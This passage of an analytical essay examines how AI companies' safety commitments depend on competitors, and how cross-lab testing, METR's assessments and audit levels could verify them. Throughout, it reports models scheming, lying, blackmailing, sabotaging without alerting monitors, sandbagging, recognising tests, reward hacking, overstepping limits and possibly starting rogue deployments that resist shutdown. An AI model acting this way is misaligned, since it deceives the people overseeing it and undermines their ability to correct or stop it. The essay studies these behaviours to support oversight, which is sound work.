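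Google was the most obvious candidate in 2018. That January, Musk had written that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. If he had been right, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to hand its work to the company its founders had set out to beat. Their emails suggest that they would not have called Google value-aligned.

It is doubtful whether the promise to step aside still binds OpenAI. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But the five principles that Altman (2026) set out in *Our principles* on 26 April 2026 do not include it, as Desmarais (2026) also pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but did not mention the clause. In June, OpenAI (2026)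 described the new principles as the guide to its work. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website later that month, so the clause may survive formally, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

Altman's text contains a weaker substitute. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment or safety problems before going further. That sounds more like a joint pause than a merger. The other developers would not have to be value-aligned, and OpenAI would not have to stop competing, but Altman gives no probability or date at which the collaboration would start.

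Altman also wants to keep power over AI decentralized. Desmarais reports that Altman has compared AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should hold. The Charter's promise is hard to reconcile with this, since a leader that absorbed its nearest competitor would gain power. OpenAI's earlier rule accepted some risk of domination to avoid an accident caused by rushing.

### When a rival releases an unprotected system

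A different promise covers rivals that OpenAI considers careless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

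If a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area, which in practice would mean lowering them. It may do so only if it meets these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
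- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is about marginal risk, the danger that OpenAI's own system adds to the danger that already exists. Suppose 100 people want an AI to help them make a pathogen, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of them. If a rival then releases an equally capable model without such safeguards, most of the 95 can use that model instead, and OpenAI's safeguards prevent much less harm.

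This reasoning works for misuse, because a malicious user can switch to another company's model. It works badly for loss of control, because a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own system any less dangerous. If a rival's system has a 10 percent chance of escaping and OpenAI's has an independent 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one escapes is 19 percent. OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards against both misaligned models and malicious users, but its section on rivals treats the two the same. The condition about overall risk should rule out weaker protection against misalignment, but OpenAI's own staff and leaders judge whether that condition is met.

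OpenAI needs rigorous confirmation, so suspicion of a rival is not enough. Testers can ask a released model for help with a weapon and see whether it refuses, which tells OpenAI something about the rival's protection against misuse. OpenAI can learn much less about whether the model obeys its developer, or about systems that the rival uses only internally.

By July 2026 OpenAI had published a separate document on how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

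### When Anthropic would pause

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic used to make a broader promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, but makes three promises that depend on its competitors.

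| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
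| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In version 3.0, "highly capable" roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

The table leaves out the most dangerous case, in which competitors are close behind and at least one of them may be careless. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, even if the competitors are in fact careful but cannot prove it. If four competitors are close and each has an independent 80 percent chance of producing strong evidence of its safety, the chance that all four do so is only 41 percent. One secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise, so the value of each company's openness depends on whether the others are open too.

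Anthropic's promise to delay is also weak because it applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, and these commitments do not specify how many months that is. A competitor could end the delay by catching up, or by convincing Anthropic that it had. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

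The company has amended the policy several times since February. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic (2026) made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and called this a clarification. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July, keeps the three promises and a statement that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. A competitor gets much less assurance from a company that is free to pause, or would consider it, than from one that has a duty to pause.

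The July version also changes when the promises take effect. Anthropic will not treat the threshold for a highly capable model as crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The promises about leads and careful competitors depend on that threshold, so they may take effect later than a reader of the February text would have expected.

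People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The blog post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if others did not. A commenter on the post quotes an older description of such policies, under which a developer would delay "if needed" to get protections in place, and thinks it would be odd if that had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". A competitor that read the same text as an unconditional commitment to pause would have been too confident in Anthropic's restraint.

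### What makes restraint between companies likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when companies will develop AI carefully on the understanding that others will do the same. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They name five factors that help:

- **High Trust:** each company expects the others to cooperate.
- **Shared Upside:** everyone gains a lot if all cooperate.
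- **Low Exposure:** a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- **Low Advantage:** a company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- **Shared Downside:** everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 6 if both are careful and 2 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 4 and the careful company gets 0. A company then expects to do better by being careful if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to be careful.

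| Change to the payoffs | How sure a company must be |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Shared Upside: mutual care is worth 8 instead of 6 | 33% |
| Low Exposure: a lone careful company gets 1 instead of 0 | 33% |
| Low Advantage: a lone corner-cutter gets 3 instead of 4 | 40% |
| Shared Downside: mutual corner-cutting is worth 1 instead of 2 | 33% |

High Trust makes a company more likely to have the confidence in its rival that it needs before it will be careful, but does not reduce how much confidence it needs. The other factors matter because trust is hard to establish. A company that is only 40 percent sure its rival will be careful would cut corners under the payoffs in the first row, but would be careful if mutual care were worth 8.

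The competitor clauses mainly limit how much a company could lose to less careful rivals by keeping its safety promises. OpenAI can relax a safeguard that no longer prevents much harm, and Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a comfortable lead or good evidence that its competitors are careful. Such clauses could also discourage companies from weakening their safeguards, since a company gains less by going first if it expects its rivals to follow. OpenAI's clause is a weak deterrent because OpenAI may not lower its safeguards to the rival's level.

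Askell and colleagues suggest that companies correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those who follow safety standards. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but note that later entrants do better in many industries because they can learn from the leader. If that were true of AI, companies would lose less by pausing and would have less need for escape clauses. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

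### Does the least careful company set the standard?

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after the company published it. The danger is that safeguards gradually weaken as each company compares itself with the worst. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would score 90 out of 100, and a careless rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards that score 30. OpenAI may weaken its safeguards as long as they stay above 30 and the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. If the rival later falls to 10, OpenAI's minimum falls too. Staying above a very careless rival is a weak standard, so most of the protection comes from the condition about overall risk, which is hard for outsiders to check.

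Anthropic defends its own change with almost the same worry. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet, so its argument depends on a prediction.

Whether a careful company reduces risk by staying in the race depends on how competition affects its own safety and its rival's. Suppose the careful company's AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless company's AI has a 20 percent chance, and only the winner's AI matters. If the careful company pauses, the risk is 20 percent. If it continues and wins half the time, the average risk falls to 12.5 percent. But it may have to cut corners to keep up. If that raises its own risk to 15 percent, the average is 17.5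 percent, only slightly better than pausing. If the competition also makes the careless company hurry, raising its risk to 30 percent, the average is 22.5 percent, and pausing would have been safer.

The case against pausing alone is therefore strong only if the careful company stays much safer than its rivals and does not make them more reckless. The company must also be right about being the careful one. OpenAI's founders thought they were more careful than Google, and every company in the race can make the same argument, even if it is wrong about itself.

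Anthropic's preferred remedy is for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, deciding which companies must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. A company that met the standard would not have to fear losing to one that ignored it, and no company would judge its own competitors. Anthropic suggests that auditors or standards bodies could begin voluntarily, but a careless company can refuse to take part. National regulation could compel it, but only within one country, so Anthropic also wants governments to harmonize their rules and standards of evidence.

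## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises about competitors require evidence about those competitors, and in 2025 the two companies collected some themselves. In June and early July, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic's report was *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI (2025) published a parallel post, in which it called the exercise the first major one of its kind between AI laboratories.

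### How the exercise worked

Anthropic tested the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason in text before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. The companies accessed the models through an API, the interface outside developers use to send prompts and get answers. Both companies relaxed some external filters that would have blocked the test prompts. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and products such as ChatGPT may behave better because they have extra protections.

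Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4, which complies with any request, to do most of the questioning. Given 250 starting instructions, this model simulated both the users and the settings in conversations that mostly ran to 32 turns and sometimes to 80. Another copy of Claude Opus 4 graded the transcripts, usually without being told which model it was grading.

OpenAI tested for scheming with 13 simulated tasks it had designed with Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception. It ran each task 100 times and recorded whether the model misbehaved and whether it then lied about its misbehavior. In one task, the model gets access to a powerful tool only if it promises its supervisor not to use it, then finds that using the tool would produce a much better outcome. In another, the model's research funding depends on a success rate staying low, and the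 model can hide bugs in the script that measures that rate.

### What the companies found

| What the test measured | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped. Opus 4 resisted more, and o3 and Sonnet 4 were the most cautious. |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
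| Sabotage without alerting a monitor | Anthropic | The Claude models succeeded much more often, mainly because they handled the test's tools better. |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores. |
| Following the developer when a user objects | OpenAI | Both Claude models did better than o3. |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. o3 answered far more often and made more false statements. |
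| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least. Opus 4 with reasoning switched on and o4-mini did worse. |

Neither company's models were clearly better. Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", but all of them behaved in worrying ways. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's finding that o3 was better aligned than its own strongest model, Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI's other three models often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model. In OpenAI's own tests, o3 was worse than both Claude models at following the developer's instructions.

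Some of the numbers are weak evidence of how the models compare. OpenAI's automatic grader scored the Claude models below o3 at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. In Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, o3 blackmailed someone in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so it doesn't compare them with the others. It treats the results as proof that such behavior can occur and doesn't use them to rank the models.

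The tests also measured behaviors that matter to a rival for different reasons. A model that schemes or ignores its developer's instructions adds to loss-of-control risk, while one that gives a stranger advice on bombs poses a misuse risk, which can arise even when the model obeys its instructions. Neither result shows whether the developer would use its AI to dominate others. A public model that refuses every harmful request gives a rival little reassurance about this, because the developer can keep a version that refuses nothing, like the one Anthropic used as its questioner.

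### What made it possible and what limited it

The exercise exposed neither company to much danger. The models were already public, and neither company had to hand over training methods or weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). This is the "Low Exposure" that Askell and colleagues say makes cooperation easier. The companies also showed each other their results before publishing, to avoid misunderstandings. Each accepted some embarrassment by letting a competitor publish its models' faults. But a company with something worse to hide in its unreleased systems could have agreed to the same terms.

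Even this limited access led to a dispute. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after the tests but before the results were published. The news became public on 1 August 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic objected that OpenAI's engineers had used its coding tool in work leading up to GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety topics such as self-harm. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. But a competitor can use the same prompts both to check a model's safety and to learn how to outperform it.

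The tests had several other limits:

- **They targeted the tester's own models.** OpenAI's testers had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models break their instructions, then replayed them to Claude, whose weaknesses may lie elsewhere. Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. Each company was therefore better at finding its own models' faults than its rival's, so a rival's good score means less than it seems to.
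- **Unfamiliar tools handicapped the visitor.** Anthropic ran most tests in a text format it had designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 percent of conversations, so a model that failed to do something harmful may just have been clumsy.
- **Anthropic could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning.** OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, but found it hard to interpret. When o3 planned to lie, it typically said so in its reasoning, while Opus 4 often deceived without using words like "lie".
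- **Neither company saw how the other trained its models.** Training records might show whether a developer had removed a bad tendency or only taught the model to hide it in familiar tests.

The results also soon became dated. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested a successor to Opus 4. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes later tests by the startup Gray Swan of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

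### Whether they have done it again

The two companies do not appear to have published a second round of tests. On 21 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that they were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* reports that each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) notes that nobody has presented the agreement as complete.

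A contract would make it harder to withdraw access during a dispute, and the rule on data addresses the fear that a tester is really doing market research. But an agreement limited to commercial models would not cover systems that a company uses only internally.

Bowman and colleagues had expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because the exercises take a lot of organizing. They thought publishing tests that anyone can run would be more scalable. Outside testers can also cover companies that have not agreed to joint testing. Gray Swan, for example, measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. UA.News reports rates of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 from Musk's company and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. US government testers can likewise examine publicly available Chinese models.

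### How much a passed test should change a rival's mind

The value of a passed test depends on how often a misaligned AI would pass it too. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose company A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that company B's AI is aligned. An aligned AI would pass a certain test 95 percent of the time, and a misaligned one would pass with probability r. If B's AI passes, Bayes' rule gives A's new confidence:

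(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × r)

| Chance that a misaligned AI passes (r) | A's confidence after a pass | A's confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 86% | 6% |
| 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

If a misaligned AI would usually fail the test, a pass raises A's confidence that the AI is aligned from 50 to 86 percent. If a misaligned AI would pass 90 percent of the time, a pass raises A's confidence from 50 to only about 51 percent, though a failure still lowers it to 33 percent.

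The difference can affect whether A is willing to pause. In the earlier two-state example, a state that was 85 percent confident in its own AI and 50 percent confident in its rival's had to be 74 percent sure that the rival would pause. That threshold would fall to 57 percent if the rival's AI passed the test in the first row, but would stay at 74 percent if it passed the test in the third row.

More tests help only if they can miss misalignment for different reasons. With the numbers in the third row, ten independent passes would raise A's confidence to 63 percent. But a misaligned AI that passes one test because it can tell it is being tested will probably pass the other nine the same way, so A would learn very little from them.

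### When a model recognizes a test

OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in both companies' models during the 2025 exercise. When asked to promise not to use the restricted tool, Claude Opus 4 reasoned that this might be "a test of decision-making under pressure". o3 concluded that an impossible programming task was probably a trap. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only because it is being tested, or it may be one that would behave well anyway.

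Training can make models more aware that they are being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives a newer figure from Apollo's test of GPT-5.5. Apollo gave the model a reason to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, by leading it to understand that high scores might cause its developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly, but its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs of evaluation awareness in 52 percent of these samples and in none of the comparison samples.

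The result would look very reassuring if A saw only the answers, but a pass is weaker evidence if the AI can recognize the test. In the first row of the table, a misaligned AI passes 15 percent of the time. If it recognized the test 52 percent of the time and always passed when it did, it would pass about 59 percent of the time overall, and a pass would raise A's confidence to only 62 percent instead of 86. This example uses Apollo's 52 percent figure to show the size of the effect and doesn't imply that GPT-5.5 is misaligned.

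Testers can partly correct for a model's awareness of being tested if they can read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company gave several outside organizations this access, which let them look for sandbagging and scheming that the model's answers alone might not reveal. But OpenAI reviews and approves what those testers publish, so a suspicious competitor would want to know whether OpenAI had withheld anything.

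Reading a model's reasoning also works only when the model writes it down. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI told Axios that this was unintentional and that Astra is not reasoning in a hidden layer.

### Whether tests can verify safety claims

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no amount of behavioral testing can establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. The last row of the table in the example above shows this case, where a pass changes nothing.

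They say that laws and policies increasingly rely on such claims, including that a model will resist loss of control or that its most dangerous capabilities have a limit. They compare the access needed to gather evidence for these claims with the access that independent testers routinely get, and call the difference the "audit gap". All seven of the laws and policies they examine most closely have this gap. They give their worst rating to California's Senate Bill 53, which kept an earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped its requirement for an outside judgement of a model's safety. The ratings depend partly on their view of what access testers should expect, but they report that the overall result holds under other reasonable choices.

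Their conclusion is narrower than the title suggests, since they accept that behavioral tests are often adequate for showing that a model has a particular capability or for measuring bias. Tests can also reveal failures, as the 2025 exercise did when GPT-4.1 explained how to turn anthrax into a weapon. Long tests reveal more than short ones. In Anthropic's tests, models often challenged a user's delusions at first but began to encourage them several turns later. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic similarly wrote in a November 2026 paper that single prompts and refusal rates can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

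A rival deciding whether to cooperate needs enough confidence to make restraint the better choice, not proof. Passing a test can supply some of that confidence if misaligned models often fail it, but nobody knows how often they would. Researchers can estimate this by giving a model a hidden objective and asking others to find it. Seth and Sankarapu describe one such experiment, in which teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the model's data. A planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so these experiments could overstate how well the tests work.

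Seth and Sankarapu would combine behavioral tests with three kinds of evidence from inside the model:

- **Linear probes** are simple classifiers that look for a pattern, such as a sign of deception, in the model's internal activity.
- **Activation patching** replaces part of that activity with activity from another run, to see which parts cause a behavior.
- **Before-and-after comparisons** show what a round of training changed inside the model.

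Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which linear probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. If a check on a whole model were equally accurate, a clean result would raise A's confidence that the model is aligned from 50 percent to at least 95 percent. But the probes classified individual responses in scenarios the researchers had chosen, and a misaligned model might not be deceptive in any of the responses A examined. Seth and Sankarapu think methods for studying a model's internals are too immature to settle the question alone.

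These methods also need access to the model's weights or internal activity, which the 2025 exercise did not provide. A company is unlikely to give its weights to a competitor, which could use them to copy the model. It would risk less by letting an independent evaluator examine the model on the company's own computers, but its competitors would then have to trust the evaluator.

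## An independent assessment inside four AI companies

A company that will not show its unreleased models to a competitor may still show them to a third party. In February 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began a pilot of this kind with four competitors: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, covers the AI agents the companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by writing and running code. METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This form of loss-of-control risk can arise before a company releases anything to the public.

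### How the pilot worked

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. The pilot went further than OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2025, when they saw only each other's public models. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving.

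METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval, but this one did not. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

The companies still had a lot of control over what became public. Until it approved disclosures, any company could withdraw without outsiders learning that it had taken part. Each could also redact or anonymize non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions. It concedes that they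 removed some interesting supporting details and that judging importance was subjective.

METR's *Featured Research* also names Amazon as a past partner in piloting risk assessments, though Amazon is not among the four participants in this report. Amazon may have joined a different pilot, but a competitor couldn't distinguish that from an unannounced withdrawal based on its absence alone.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Donations fund it, and El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that it raised 71 million dollars in six months. AI companies do give it access to models and tokens, the units of text they use to measure model usage.

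### What METR concluded

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The evidence about motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. The incidents came from public documents, private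 reports by the companies and METR's own tests, so the total doesn't show how often agents misbehave. A company that looks hard for incidents and reports them honestly may also appear worse than one that does neither.

The assessment could give a competitor some reassurance about early 2026, but it would soon be out of date. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it published nine weeks after the assessment window closed.

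METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. As of 23 October, its list of assessments did not include a second Frontier Risk Report, and none appears to have come out by early November. On 5 November METR published a different kind of study, covering only Anthropic, that estimated how much faster the company was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

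### Four levels of assurance

How much a competitor should rely on such an assessment depends on what the assessor could have missed. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At higher levels, auditors examine more of the company and take less on trust. The paper warns that an audit can be right about the part auditors examined and still mislead people about the company as a whole. For example, auditors may find that a company controls its best-known product well but miss a riskier model that only its staff use.

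An AAL-1 audit gives limited assurance about one system. It typically takes a few weeks and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors query several versions of the model, read its reasoning, switch some of its safeguards on and off, and see limited internal information. They can then say, for example, that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. They take most of the company's statements at face value, so they would not detect deliberate concealment.

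At AAL-2, which gives moderate assurance, an audit takes months and might cost a million dollars or more. Auditors get partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates its compute, and interviews with staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They can then confirm, for instance, that a company followed its own rules when it released a particular model. This can expose sloppiness or selective reporting, but the auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

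AAL-3, or high assurance, would require full access to every model, authority to investigate anything, and continuous monitoring over several years. The auditors would also track the company's computing power closely enough to claim that the company had made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Someone other than the company would have to pay them. Compromised monitoring equipment, tampered chips or collusion between several parties could still fool them. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

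Under AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be trying to cheat. Several independently selected teams would inspect data centres at short notice, read logs that nobody can alter without leaving traces, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees could earn a bounty for revealing unaccounted compute. The auditors could then confirm that a company was keeping to agreed restrictions even if it had the resources and motivation to evade them. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and suggest that verifying cooperation between the United States and China may require it. In January 2026, they thought AAL-4 was not yet feasible but could become so by late 2027 at the earliest, if large investments began soon. They estimate that AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year, which is little compared with what these companies spend on compute.

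An example with invented numbers shows why a distrustful state would want the higher levels. Suppose states A and B have agreed not to train superintelligence, and A wants to know whether B's developer is secretly training it anyway. An honest developer always passes the audit. The table shows A's confidence that the developer is honest after it passes.

| Level | Chance that the audit catches a cheat | A's confidence if it started at 60% | A's confidence if it started at 20% |
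|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 5% | 61% | 21% |
| AAL-2 | 20% | 65% | 24% |
| AAL-3 | 70% | 83% | 45% |
| AAL-4 | 95% | 97% | 83% |

In the trust dilemma from the first section, a state that saw being at its rival's mercy as a disaster needed to be about 72 percent sure that the rival would hold back. If A starts out 60 percent sure, AAL-3 is enough to make it hold back too, but if it starts at 20 percent, only AAL-4 is enough. The first two levels hardly affect A's decision in either case because a cheating rival would usually pass them.

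The METR pilot took place after Brundage and colleagues had written their paper, so placing it on the scale is a matter of judgement. It is probably best described as AAL-1 with some features of AAL-2. It looked at how whole companies used AI, including unreleased models, which goes beyond an AAL-1 audit of one system. But the assessment window lasted only a month, and METR relied partly on what the companies told it. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In that review, METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further non-public evidence from the company. The November study of Anthropic was closer to AAL-2 in depth, with about 11 weeks of work, data on training compute and some 15 staff interviews, although it addressed a narrower question.

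A distrustful state would therefore learn little from the pilot about whether a company was cheating. A competitor in the same country might accept weaker evidence, since it can usually assume that a rival would be reluctant to lie to an auditor when courts, journalists and former employees might expose the lie.

### Companies decide whether to take part

A company with something to hide can refuse an assessment or leave once it starts to go badly. If everyone knew who had been invited, competitors could treat a refusal as a warning sign. Because companies could exit silently, competitors did not have this information.

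METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, which it says is partly why it offered the silent exit. A reader commenting on METR's summary wrote that the underlying problem is that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. But METR had no power to compel the companies, and the pilot might not have happened on stricter terms.

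Brundage and colleagues suggest other sources of pressure on companies to accept audits. Governments could require audits of the AI they buy, and insurers could offer better terms to audited companies. If a company refused access without an adequate reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Brundage and colleagues also warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear costs that their competitors avoid. This is a form of the exposure that Askell and colleagues say discourages cooperation.

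In September 2026, executives of six large companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and NPR notes that evaluators have no uniform set of rules to follow.

Relying on voluntary assessment is a bigger problem between states. METR has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, but lists them as done without the companies' involvement. Without a developer's cooperation, an assessor can't see the developer's internal systems or find out how its staff use them.

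### Companies control what comes out

In the November study, Anthropic let METR see much more than it could publish. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the terms let Anthropic redact anything. METR could describe the access it had, mention that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

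Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the details of what was speeding up the company's work were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would risk giving others "a road map" to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

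His argument is a commercial version of the transparency-security tradeoff that Katzke and Futerman describe between states. If the evidence shows how to build AI faster, publishing it would speed up the race that the assessment is meant to make safer. But a company could give the same reason for removing evidence that was merely embarrassing, and a competitor reading the report couldn't tell the difference. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would let a body that supervises auditors read the unredacted report, so someone other than the assessor could check the company's reasons for the redactions.

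An assessor may also soften its findings without being asked. METR admits that concern for its relationships affected some of its decisions in the pilot. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It still stands by its conclusions.

There is some evidence that METR will publicly contradict a company that has given it access. In November it said that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument about the risks of automated research, it published both its original review and an update, and said that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. These cases don't show what METR would do if a finding put that access at risk.

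Companies can also limit an assessment before it begins. In November 2026 OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve research team members and choose which staff they speak to. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) These restrictions have legitimate uses but would also let OpenAI steer assessors away from a problem.

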